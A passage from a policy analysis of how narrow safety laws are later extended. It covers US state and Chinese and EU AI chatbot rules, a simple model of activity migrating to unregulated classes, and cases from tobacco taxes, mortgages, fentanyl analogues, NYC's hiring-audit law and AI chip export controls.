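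How often extensions seem to arrive on time depends on which cases historians write about. Suppose legislatures pass 100 laws that each cover one class and promise to consider another later, and 40 of the extensions arrive on time. If historians write about half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, readers will know of 20 successes and six failures, and will think 77 percent of extensions arrive on time. If scandal attracts more attention, and historians write about half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, readers will know of 30 failures and four successes, and will think the rate is 12 percent.

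The five cases probably suffer from both kinds of bias. People celebrate the Montreal Protocol because it is one of the few environmental treaties that worked. TSCA is famous because it failed so badly that reformers spent years publicizing its faults, and GAO examined 510(k) because Congress ordered a study. Many of the sources also had a stake in what they described. Birmpili was describing her own organization's treaty, and the FAA and the SEC were defending rules they had written. Their dates and figures are useful, but their explanations of why an extension succeeded or failed need more caution.

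A list of famous cases includes almost no product classes that a legislature left out of a law and that turned out to be harmless, and this is its most serious omission. Leaving those classes out was correct, but nobody holds hearings when nothing goes wrong. The list therefore makes narrow laws look more dangerous than they are, and makes it hard to tell a broken promise to extend a law from a sensible decision not to.

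No study appears to have counted how often promised extensions happen across a full set of laws. A study would need to choose its cases before knowing how they ended, for example by listing every federal safety rule from one decade that exempted or delayed some class. For each, researchers would record whether evidence of serious harm later appeared and whether an extension followed within, say, ten years. Among the classes that proved harmful, the share later covered would be an estimate of *q*. The share of classes for which anyone collected adequate evidence would give some information about *s*.

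The nearest substitute is a count within a single program. In one program, fewer than 200 of 62,000 chemicals were tested, and in another, four of 24 device types were reclassified. These counts are less selective than a comparison of famous laws because they cover every chemical or device type in their group, and they suggest slow progress. But Congress and its auditors already suspected both programs of failing, so other agencies may have done better.

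Grandfathering could do less harm with AI than with older products such as chemicals, which stay the same for 40 years. Companies replace their AI models every few months, so an exemption for products already on the market might soon cover very little. But under the device law, the exemption passed from each product to its successors through the test of substantial equivalence, and companies were still introducing new devices of old types three decades later. An AI law would have a similar effect if it treated each updated model as the same product.

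## AI rules that have already been extended

AI laws are only a few years old, but lawmakers have already changed or added to several of them. New York widened its chatbot law after about 17 months. China followed its first AI measure with rules for other kinds of service. The EU added general-purpose models to the AI Act before passing it, and added another banned practice two years after the act took effect. These changes came much faster than those for old medical devices or industrial chemicals. California, however, gave companies that run chatbots more duties without extending its law to other kinds of system.

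### New York's two chatbot laws

Legislators took the language of New York's 2025 law on AI companions from a broader bill and put it in the state budget, according to Pluribus News. They left out sections requiring a parent's permission before a minor used a companion chatbot and making companies liable for chatbots that promote self-harm. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, called the law "an essential first step" and said children needed more protection.

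*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, which took effect in November 2025, defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that does only two of these falls outside the definition. The law also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help.

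That definition fits apps sold as virtual friends, but one of the best-known cases of alleged harm involved a general assistant. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) recounts his family's allegation that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking their help. In January 2026 Senator Gonzalez, who had sponsored the broader New York bill, introduced S9051. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, said legislators had to prevent deaths like Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

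The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", including the AI companions covered by the 2025 law. Its exemptions are also narrower. A tool for efficiency, research or technical help is exempt only if the company offers it solely for that purpose and it cannot respond on other topics, so marketing a chatbot as a productivity tool is no longer enough to exempt it.

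Companies may not offer any of twelve kinds of feature to minors or to users whose age they have not checked. Each violation can cost up to $25,000. The attorney general can add features to the list by regulation, without another vote. The 2025 law stays in force, and companion apps have to comply with both laws.

The Business Council of New York State opposed an earlier version of the bill in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that the 2025 law had been in effect for less than six months and that the attorney general had not yet had a chance to enforce it. The council also thought the definition would cover homework tutors, language-learning apps and coding assistants that pose none of the dangers of an AI companion. The final law dropped a ban on chatbots using words such as "I" and "me" and a right for injured users to sue for punitive damages, both of which the council had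 criticized. It kept the broad definition and did not exempt schools.

### California's stricter rules for the same class

California's *Senate Bill No. 243*, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, operators must also give a break reminder every three hours and take reasonable steps to block sexually explicit images.

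Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that would have kept minors away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, but he promised to build on SB 243 the following year. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, but halted it after child safety groups and others argued that the legislature should handle the matter. Senator Padilla, who had written SB 243, drew on the ballot measure's framework for SB 1119. The Senate passed it 39 to 0, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, 11 months after the first law. His promise probably helped the bill become law, and the prospect of voters writing the rules may have helped too.

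SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, takes its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Operators that allow children will have to assess a new chatbot's risks to children before releasing it, and submit to independent audits. By default, a child's chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications. Sessions are limited to one hour, with a total of two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. Most of these duties begin in July 2027.

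The law protects more children than SB 243 did, even though it covers no new class of chatbot. SB 243's rules for minors applied only when an operator knew that a user was a minor. Operators must now determine every user's age or give everyone the main protections designed for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The law is narrower than SB 243 in that it exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that offer one only to their staff.

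Industry groups asked California to wait, as they had in New York. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) urged legislators to learn from SB 243 before adding to it. The chamber also objected that nobody could reliably say what would cause "severe" emotional harm to a hypothetical reasonable child, and that there were too few qualified auditors. It opposed letting the attorney general share audit reports with outside researchers. The July version of the bill would have sent every report to the attorney general, but under the final law the attorney general can obtain a report only for cause and must keep it confidential.

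Operators' first annual reports under SB 243 are due in July 2027, the month when most of SB 1119's duties begin. California therefore tightened its rules before it had the information the first law was supposed to collect. New York did not wait for evidence from its first law either. In both states, the pressure to act came mainly from deaths and lawsuits. This supports the claim that legislators can revisit their rules quickly, but not that they will first learn from regulating a small class of systems.

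### One assistant under five definitions

A hypothetical general assistant is sold for writing, coding and homework. It remembers what a user said last week and uses it to personalize answers. It will discuss a breakup or an illness if the user brings it up, but it never asks about feelings unprompted.

| Law | Main test | Is the assistant covered? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | No, because it does not ask unprompted emotional questions; the exclusion for productivity tools may also apply |
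| California SB 243 and SB 1119 | Can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations | Probably |
| New York S9051B | Converses in natural language and adapts to the user | Yes, on the law's wording |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Open to the public and primarily simulates human conversation | Probably, as a separate app |
| GUARD Act, a federal proposal | Designed or marketed for companionship | No |

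Whether California's SB 243 covers a general assistant depends on the assistant's memory. Eichen and Leong think the law is likely to cover some general chatbots, provided they can recall earlier interactions and meet social needs when a user asks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly named ChatGPT and Gemini as general models that can also be companion chatbots. Unlike New York's 2025 law, SB 243 does not mention stored user history, which makes it slightly broader, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. But it would be hard for an assistant to sustain a relationship if it kept nothing from earlier conversations.

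S9051B applies whether or not a chatbot remembers anything, so removing the assistant's memory would not exempt it. The law bars a chatbot talking to a minor from using information about the user's health or personal life from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling or regulation that applied the new definition to a particular product, so the answer in the table could change if a court reads the law more narrowly.

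If New York's definition covers general assistants, S9051B is a large extension. California would have less need for a similar extension, since its first definition already covered many of the same products.

### The spread to other states

Ten more states passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026, bringing the total to twelve by September. Eichen and Leong (2026) describe the laws as "more alike than they are different" in *chatbot laws coming to a state near you*. Chatbot bills also had support from both parties. Of the 98 that the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking early that year, Democrats had introduced 53 percent and Republicans 46 percent.

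Some of the later laws are broader than the early ones. Tobey and colleagues found that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", whether or not it forms a lasting relationship with the user. Connecticut also bars companies from offering minors a bot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions, a test much like the one in the bill Newsom had vetoed. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that other states might copy the newer California and New York laws in 2027.

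### Chatbots inside larger services

A broad definition may still leave out important products if the law exempts chatbots built into other products. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, identified bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona that covered chatbots open to the public but excluded embedded features. Colorado's *HB26-1263* (Colorado General Assembly), as introduced, excluded any feature within another application that was not itself a conversational AI service. Such wording might cover an assistant offered as a separate app but not the same assistant inside a social network.

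Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared six similar bills in March 2026 and found this kind of exemption in all but Georgia's. It suggested that Meta and Google could benefit, since both have popular chatbots inside other services. Google had publicly supported the Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona bills, and one of its representatives had proposed changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. In September, NPR's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that Google was pushing for loopholes in such laws. Based on these reports, Google probably wanted the exemptions. The bills' shared wording suggests some coordination but does not show who drafted them.

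Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google was consistent about the provisions it wanted. He himself objected to the rules on minors, saying companies could not verify a user's age without invading privacy. Other business groups argued for narrow coverage in general. The Business Council's worry about harmless tools would apply to a help window in a spreadsheet program, which might need a suicide protocol under broader rules.

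Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared that these bills would cement weak protections because legislators would believe they had solved the problem. Not all the exemptions survived. A Colorado Senate committee adopted a version that exempted embedded features only if they were not designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage dependence, and were not part of a social media platform (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*). Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 29 (Fox and Shah, 2026, *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*).

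Google's support did not guarantee that a bill would pass in the form the company wanted. Google had supported a bill in Hawaii with extensive exclusions, but Tobey and colleagues report that Hawaii's law is the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business or other narrow uses. Arizona was not among the twelve states, and Nebraska enacted its rules through a different bill.

### China's successive measures

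China has extended its AI rules by writing a measure for each new technology and reusing parts of the earlier ones. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, led this work without needing a new statute each time. Its measure on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Its deep synthesis measure followed in January 2023, amid concern about deepfakes, and used the same algorithm registry as the earlier measure.

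The regulator issued the deep synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules already covered software that writes text or answers questions, but focused on false content and labels. By April 2023 the regulator had published a draft measure on generative AI, and the final version took effect that August. It required providers whose services could influence public opinion to file their algorithms under the recommendation measure, and all providers to label images and video under the deep synthesis measure. It also added new duties for training data.

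The generative AI measure thus mainly added duties rather than covering new systems, much as SB 1119 did in California. It was also more lenient than the draft, which required output to be true and accurate. The final version called on providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted organizations that developed generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Starting in September 2025, another measure strengthened the labeling rules by requiring AI-generated content to carry both visible labels and hidden marks in its files.

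Rules for human-like chatbots began with a December 2025 draft, which covered services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Many of these services were already subject to the generative AI measure. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours, have a person take over a conversation if a user expressed suicidal intent, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. The draft reused the algorithm registry and required a security assessment for services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

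In China, a single regulator has quickly extended its own AI rules to new technologies. But it also uses those rules to control political content, which gives it a motive for extending them that regulators elsewhere may not have. Its speed is therefore weak evidence of how fast an elected legislature would act on safety alone.

### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The EU added general-purpose models to its AI law before passing it. The Commission's April 2021 draft in effect left these models out, as Gebru and colleagues complained. National governments began to discuss the gap in 2022. Their common position, adopted six days after ChatGPT's release, would have applied some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out how.

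In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on developers of general-purpose models into the EU's AI Act. In November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, but negotiators agreed on binding duties in December. Developers of general-purpose models now have to document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

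ChatGPT did not start this extension, but it is probably why the final duties were much more definite than the governments' first plan. Negotiators agreed on them about a year after its release. The duties took effect in August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

Timing also helped, because lawmakers were still negotiating the act in 2023 and could change the draft. If the EU had passed the act a year earlier, it would have needed an amending law, and companies would have had an existing exclusion to defend.

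### The ban on sexual deepfakes

In 2026, the EU amended its AI Act to include a ban on sexual deepfakes. The ban was not in the original bill, the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the Act and delay its high-risk duties. Around the new year, users of the social network X used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualized images of real women and children. Parliament and the national governments then added the ban. The EU Council gave final approval on June 29, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

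The Council approved the ban only about six months after the scandal. Lawmakers could move this fast partly because they had a bill at hand, and few people wanted to defend "nudification" apps. Adding a ban was also simpler than writing new tests or standards.

The same law reduced the AI Act's coverage elsewhere. It stopped the act from applying directly to products under the EU's machinery regulation, and left the Commission to add AI requirements through the machinery rules. It also let the Commission limit how the act applies where laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts have similar requirements. A government that reopens a broad law to extend it may therefore weaken other parts of it.

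Both of the EU's extensions went through the full legislature. Neither involved the Commission's power to add uses to the high-risk list.

### Intervals, triggers and a short record

The table counts from the earlier rule to the later one, except where it gives another starting point.

| Change | Interval | Main trigger | New systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law to S9051B | About 17 months | Deaths and lawsuits; unfinished parts of an earlier bill | General assistants, on the law's wording |
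| California SB 243 to SB 1119 | 11 months | Deaths and lawsuits; Newsom's promise | None, but more duties |
| China: recommendation to deep synthesis | 10 months | Deepfakes | Software that generates content |
| China: deep synthesis to generative AI | 7 months | ChatGPT | Few, but more duties |
| China: generative AI to the human-like chatbot draft | 28 months | Emotional dependence and risks to minors | Few, but more duties |
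| EU: general-purpose models | 32 months from the first draft; 12 from ChatGPT | ChatGPT | General-purpose models |
| EU: ban on sexual deepfakes | 23 months from the act's start; about six from the scandal | Grok images | Systems that make such images |

A record of two to four years can show that fast extensions are possible, but not how long extensions usually take, because the slower ones won't have happened yet. Suppose laws leave out 100 classes of AI, and each year lawmakers cover a tenth of those that remain. After three years they will have covered about 27 classes, with an average wait of about two years, but the average wait for all 100 classes would be ten years.

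The rules that were extended quickly also had unusual advantages, because most Americans and Europeans can understand a teenager's death or a fake nude photograph without knowing how a model works, and journalists could name the companies involved. A hiring program that rejects slightly too many older applicants gives journalists no such story, and neither does a model that falls just below a compute threshold and has not yet helped anyone cause a disaster. None of the three American frontier laws has lowered its threshold, and New York has narrowed its law.

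The chatbot laws suggest that when children suffer visible harm, the chance that lawmakers will learn of a danger and act on it may reach the two-thirds needed in the two-period example. They are little evidence that the chance would be as high for harms that are gradual, hard to trace or still hypothetical.

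## Whether activity moves into the classes left out

A safety rule can make the classes it leaves out grow while legislators decide whether to cover them, because compliance costs money and businesses look for cheaper ways to do the same thing. The economist Charles Goodhart called this the boundary problem in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008). He argued that any effective rule puts the businesses it covers at a disadvantage to those just outside it, so activity moves to the unregulated side. Lawyers and economists call it regulatory arbitrage when a company lawfully arranges its product or business to fall in a less regulated class while doing much the same thing.

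An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report Goodhart wrote with four co-authors, gives several examples. Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, commercial banks set up separate investment vehicles and hedge funds to earn returns that regulation made harder to earn inside the bank. When markets fell, many of the losses came back to the banks, and the arrangement surprised many supervisors. Something similar had happened in Britain in the early 1970s. Smaller "fringe" banks were doing much of the property lending, partly because of controls on the main banks, and they collapsed with the property market in autumn 1973. The Bank of England organized a rescue of the better ones, and in 1979 Parliament extended regulation to all banks.

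Goodhart did not think governments could escape the problem by regulating all financial institutions alike or by regulating none. He considered the first option incompatible with a market economy and thought voters would not accept the second. He also warned that a rule may be ineffective if companies are not trying to avoid it.

### A formula for migration

Suppose a rule covers *N* products that each do an amount *h* of harm a year. The rule prevents a share *r* of the harm from products that stay in the class. A share *m* of the products moves to an excluded class, where each does *k* of harm. The harm the rule averts is:

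*N*[*rh*(1 − *m*) + *m*(*h* − *k*)]

The first term is the harm the rule prevents among the products that stay. The second is the change in harm from those that move, which counts against the rule if they become more dangerous. That could happen because regulators know less about unregulated businesses, and those businesses may manage their risks less carefully.

Suppose 1,000 products each do one unit of harm, and a rule halves the harm from each product it covers. If no products move into the classes left out, the rule averts 500 units. If 30 percent move and stay as harmful as before, it averts 350. If each product that moves does 1.5 units of harm, the rule averts only 200, and if each does 2.5, it increases total harm by 100 units.

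Compliance costs determine whether extending the rule is worthwhile. Suppose compliance costs 0.2 per product, in the same units as harm. Under the narrow rule 700 products comply, at a cost of 140, so the rule is worth having when *k* is 1 or 1.5 but not when it is 2.5. If the legislature extends the rule to the excluded class, moving no longer saves money. Assume the 300 products return to their original form, so the rule averts the full 500 units of harm. Covering them costs another 60, but the extension may also burden harmless products that were always in the excluded class. The last column shows how many of these the extension could cover before its costs exceeded its benefits.

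| Harm from each moved product (*k*) | Harm averted by the narrow rule | Further harm averted by extending it | Harmless products the extension could also cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 150 | 450 |
| 1.5 | 200 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 2.5 | −100 | 600 | 2,700 |

Extending the rules can be worthwhile even if most of the products they newly cover are harmless, provided the ones that moved are dangerous enough. The case for extending them is stronger if the products that were always outside the rules also do some harm. Once each of those does more than 0.4 units of harm, covering it is worthwhile even if nothing has moved, because halving that harm saves more than the 0.2 units that compliance costs.

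Migration also makes it riskier to plan on extending a rule later. In the two-period example, waiting was the better choice if the chance of a later extension, *q*, was above two-thirds and the legislature was sure to learn whether the excluded class was dangerous. If migration raises the harm from a dangerous excluded class by a quarter, to $50 million in the first period and $150 million in the second, the average cost of waiting becomes $(100 − 45*q*) million, and waiting is better only if *q* exceeds eight-ninths. If the extra products also raise the cost of a later extension by a quarter, waiting costs at least $62.5 million on average, so the legislature should cover the class at the start for $60 million.

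These results depend on *m* and *k*, which regulators rarely know in advance. Older cases give some idea of how large *m* can be.

### American tobacco taxes

Some of the clearest measurements come from tobacco taxes. In 2009 Congress raised federal tobacco taxes and set equivalent rates for cigarettes, small cigars and roll-your-own tobacco, which people use to make cigarettes at home. It left much lower rates on pipe tobacco and cheap large cigars. The federal tax is now $24.78 on a pound of roll-your-own tobacco and $2.83 on a pound of pipe tobacco, according to GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2025). But the legal definitions distinguish the two by packaging, labeling and suitability for a particular use, and specify no physical difference. Manufacturers had long marketed very similar tobacco as both kinds. One expert told GAO that the switch in labels to pipe tobacco seemed to happen "overnight".

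Cigars count as small if they weigh up to three pounds per thousand, and as large if they weigh more. A manufacturer that sells a thousand cigars for $50 owes $50.33 in tax if they are small and $26.38 if they are large, so making each cigar slightly heavier saves almost $24. An earlier report, GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2012), compared monthly sales shortly before the change with monthly sales two and a half years after it.

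| Product | Tax treatment from 2009 | Sales in January 2009 | Sales in September 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-your-own tobacco | Higher | About 2 million pounds | 315,000 pounds |
| Pipe tobacco | Lower | About 240,000 pounds | Over 3 million pounds |
| Small cigars | Higher | About 430 million | 60 million |
| Large cigars | Lower if cheap | 411 million | Over 1 billion |

GAO had no comparison group of smokers whose taxes stayed the same. But the shift was so large and fast, and the products so similar, that it is hard to explain by anything other than the tax change. It has also lasted. Between fiscal years 2008 and 2024, roll-your-own tobacco fell from 78 percent to 5 percent of the combined market for the two kinds of loose tobacco, while large cigars rose from half of all cigars to 98 percent.

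Sales of pipe tobacco rose by about 2.8 million pounds a month, more than the 1.7 million that roll-your-own tobacco lost. Some of the difference probably came from smokers who used to buy factory-made cigarettes, whose tax had also gone up. But most smokers did not switch. In fiscal year 2024, cigars, pipe tobacco and roll-your-own tobacco together made up only 14 percent of smoking tobacco sales. Almost all sales moved where a product needed only a new label or a little extra weight, but a much smaller share moved where customers would have had to roll their own cigarettes.

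The lost revenue came to between $2.5 billion and $3.9 billion by September 2018, according to GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2019). In 2012 GAO suggested that Congress consider equalizing the two rates on loose tobacco. As of July 2025 Congress had not equalized them, although doing so would have required no new evidence or regulator.

GAO measured taxes rather than illness, but relabeling a product also changed how a health law applied to it. In 2012 the FDA regulated cigarettes and roll-your-own tobacco, but not yet pipe tobacco or cigars. A manufacturer that relabeled its product as pipe tobacco or cigars therefore also avoided the federal restrictions on flavors, sales and distribution. Something similar may have happened with e-cigarettes. In 2020 the FDA announced that it would prioritize enforcement against certain flavored cartridges for reusable devices, and sales of disposable devices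 then rose notably. One expert told GAO that the restriction was part of the reason, but sales data for e-cigarettes are too patchy to measure how many users switched.

### Mortgages and light trucks

The tobacco figures compare sales before and after a change. Research on American mortgages has a stronger design because it compares places where the same rules had different effects. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that lenders that do not take deposits, and so avoid many of the rules for banks, nearly doubled their share of new home loans between 2007 and 2015. Banks faced new burdens, including higher capital requirements and lawsuits over past mortgages, and these were heavier in some areas than in others.

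Banks cut their lending more where the burdens were heavier, and non-banks filled only part of the gap, so some lending seems to have stopped instead of moving. A count of where the remaining loans went would miss that effect. In Buchak and colleagues' model, regulation accounts for about 60 percent of the non-banks' growth and better technology for about 30 percent, so a regulator who attributed all of the growth to the rules would have overestimated migration considerably.

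Migration is hard to measure without such a comparison, as the growth of light trucks in the United States shows. For years American fuel-economy rules required a manufacturer's cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon but its light trucks only 20.7. At those averages, a truck uses about a third more fuel per mile than a car. Sport utility vehicles and minivans generally counted as trucks, and so did Chrysler's PT Cruiser, which most buyers would have called a car. Light trucks rose from about a fifth of new vehicles in the mid-1970s to about half by the early 2000s.

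The rules gave manufacturers a reason to build vehicles that met the definition, but cheap gasoline, changing tastes and a 25 percent tariff that protected American truck makers from imports also helped sales. The trend therefore cannot show how many buyers would have chosen a car without the rules. Regulators moved many two-wheel-drive sport utility vehicles into the car class starting with the 2011 model year, after the vehicles had been popular for two decades.

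### Controlling a whole class of drugs

If companies move to the nearest substitute, a legislature can try to draw the class widely enough to include it. American drug regulators did this with chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl. Manufacturers of illegal drugs can alter the molecule slightly to produce an analogue not listed in any rule. From 2015 to the start of February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) placed 17 such substances under temporary control, according to DEA's *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). A temporary order typically took more than a year, and new analogues appeared in the meantime. Prosecutors could still bring cases over an unlisted analogue, but they had to prove its similarity to a controlled drug each time.

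On February 6, 2018, the DEA controlled the whole class. Its order covered any substance related to fentanyl by one or more of five structural changes, unless another rule already controlled it. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) reports that the DEA identified 26 new analogues in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the roughly 30 months after it. The newer analogues were also rarer. Laboratories reported one older analogue, acryl fentanyl, more than four times as often as all 12 combined.

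The same report also counts analogues not controlled by name. That count fell by 89 percent, mostly because the DEA had listed 11 common analogues by name shortly before the class-wide order. Police laboratories filed 7,058 reports of analogues not controlled by name in 2016 and 2017, and 787 in the next two years. The later count leaves out the 11 newly listed analogues, which laboratories reported 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. Including them brings the later count to 5,852, a fall of about 17 percent. Reports of all fentanyl analogues and related compounds, including those controlled by name, rose from 28,464 to 43,967.

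The evidence therefore suggests that class-wide control discouraged people from inventing variants, but not that it reduced the supply of this family of drugs. GAO did not try to establish what discouraged new variants. Other possible causes include China's own class-wide control, introduced in May 2019, as well as prices, detection methods and police priorities. DEA officials accepted that other factors contributed but considered their own order the main cause.

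Some of the activity then moved outside the wider class. *In vitro structure–activity relationships and forensic case series of emerging 2-benzylbenzimidazole 'nitazene'* reports that opioids with quite different structures emerged in response to the class-wide bans in the United States and China. Nitazenes became the most common of them. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)*, an Australian study of deaths, more cautiously describes the bans as "associated with" the arrival of other opioids, which have proved highly toxic. Chemists at a Swiss company had first made nitazenes in the late 1950s, so a substitute outside any class based on fentanyl's structure was already in the scientific literature.

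In terms of the formula, a wider class may have reduced *m* without removing the risk of a high *k*. The wider class also covered substances that might be harmless or useful. Two fentanyl analogues had no potential for abuse, and naloxone, which reverses overdoses, closely resembles heroin. Scientists need special approval to study drugs in the strictest category, and federal officials and some research organizations told GAO that getting all the permissions can take more than a year. The DEA replied that it had approved all 28 researchers who applied to work on these substances. Congress accepted the trade-off and made the control permanent in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

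Legislators who regulate one kind of chatbot at a time may have the same difficulty the DEA had when it controlled one molecule at a time, if developers can change a product faster than officials can describe it. Unlike drug traffickers, though, most companies that make AI products would obey a rule that clearly applied to them.

### New York City's hiring law

The best-studied AI case shows how a law can make it impossible to measure whether activity moves outside its scope. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly audit for racial and gender bias, post a summary of it online, and tell applicants about the tool. The law covers software that uses machine learning to "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. City regulators read this to mean that the employer relies on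 the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might consider its tool outside the law, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders could not tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

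The definition depends on how much an employer relies on a tool, so two employers using the same software can have different duties, and the law may protect an applicant at one but not the other. If all 391 employers used covered tools, about 95 percent of them did not visibly comply. If only 18 did, every employer that had to post an audit had posted one. So *m* could be anywhere from zero to very high.

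Employers had a reason to conclude that the law did not apply. The largest possible fine was about $547,500 a year, and an audit that revealed bias could lead to much more expensive discrimination claims. In nearly all the published audits, every group's selection rate was more than four-fifths of the most-selected group's, which meets a common rule of thumb for fair hiring. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. Suppose 100 employers each use one covered tool, and 60 of the tools pass this test. If half the employers with passing tools publish their audits, but only one in 20 of the others do, 30 of the 32 published audits, or 94 percent, will show a pass.

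Some employers may have avoided the law by giving up the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had made employers cautious, and that a public tracker listed 25 companies with posted audits. If so, these employers moved screening to a class the law leaves out, people who read résumés. Whether this helped applicants depends on whether those people are less biased than the software, and no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers.

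Government auditors had more access two years later but still could not determine how many employers had moved out of the law's reach. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city agency had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI (summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The agency had received two complaints in two years, and operators correctly routed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls. The law firm DLA Piper wrote in *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that the audit found enforcement ineffective.

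The state's auditors found so many problems the city had overlooked that outright violation is now a more likely explanation for some of the missing audits. Extending the law to more kinds of hiring tool would do little to prevent such violations. If employers had to register every automated hiring tool, including those they consider exempt, the register would show which employers claim an exemption and why.

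### Chips, driver assistance and medical advice

Export controls on AI chips are a clearer example of a company moving a product across a boundary, because the thresholds are numerical and the company announced what it was doing. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Within weeks the chipmaker Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of an existing chip with slower connections. It later did the same with a more powerful chip, calling the modified version the H800. In October 2023 the government dropped the limit on connection speed and brought both chips under the rule.

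That extension took only a year. The agency could change the threshold without a new statute and knew which products had prompted the change. The delay still mattered, because the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia responded to the tighter rule with the H20, which had much less processing power. When a company has to give up that much performance to stay below a limit, the rule has achieved part of what it was meant to achieve, so a redesign does not always mean the rule failed.

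It is harder to say whether developers of driver assistance chose their class to avoid regulation. California requires companies to get a permit before testing automated vehicles on public roads and to report how often a person had to take over. These rules don't cover systems that need a driver's constant supervision. Tesla told state officials that its software for city streets was driver assistance, so it did not file these reports for customers' cars. The software did need supervision, and Tesla might have sold it in the same form without these rules. But drivers can come to trust a system that steers, brakes and changes lanes, whatever its legal class.

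Federal regulators responded to the uncertainty by collecting information about both classes. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report certain crashes involving either automated vehicles or driver assistance. In about the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes with driver assistance and 130 with automated driving. The agency warned that the totals were not adjusted for the number of vehicles of each kind on the road, so they cannot show which was safer. The reports still gave investigators a record of crashes in the class with fewer rules, at far less cost than making driver assistance meet the full requirements for automated cars.

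American law treats some software that helps doctors make decisions as a medical device, which needs authorization from the FDA. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested two general language models that had no such authorization. Both readily gave the kind of advice that would make other software a medical device. The experiment shows that a general model can give the same kind of advice as a regulated product. It does not show that any company abandoned a medical device and sold a chatbot instead, and it did not measure how often doctors or patients relied on such advice.

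### Products that were always outside

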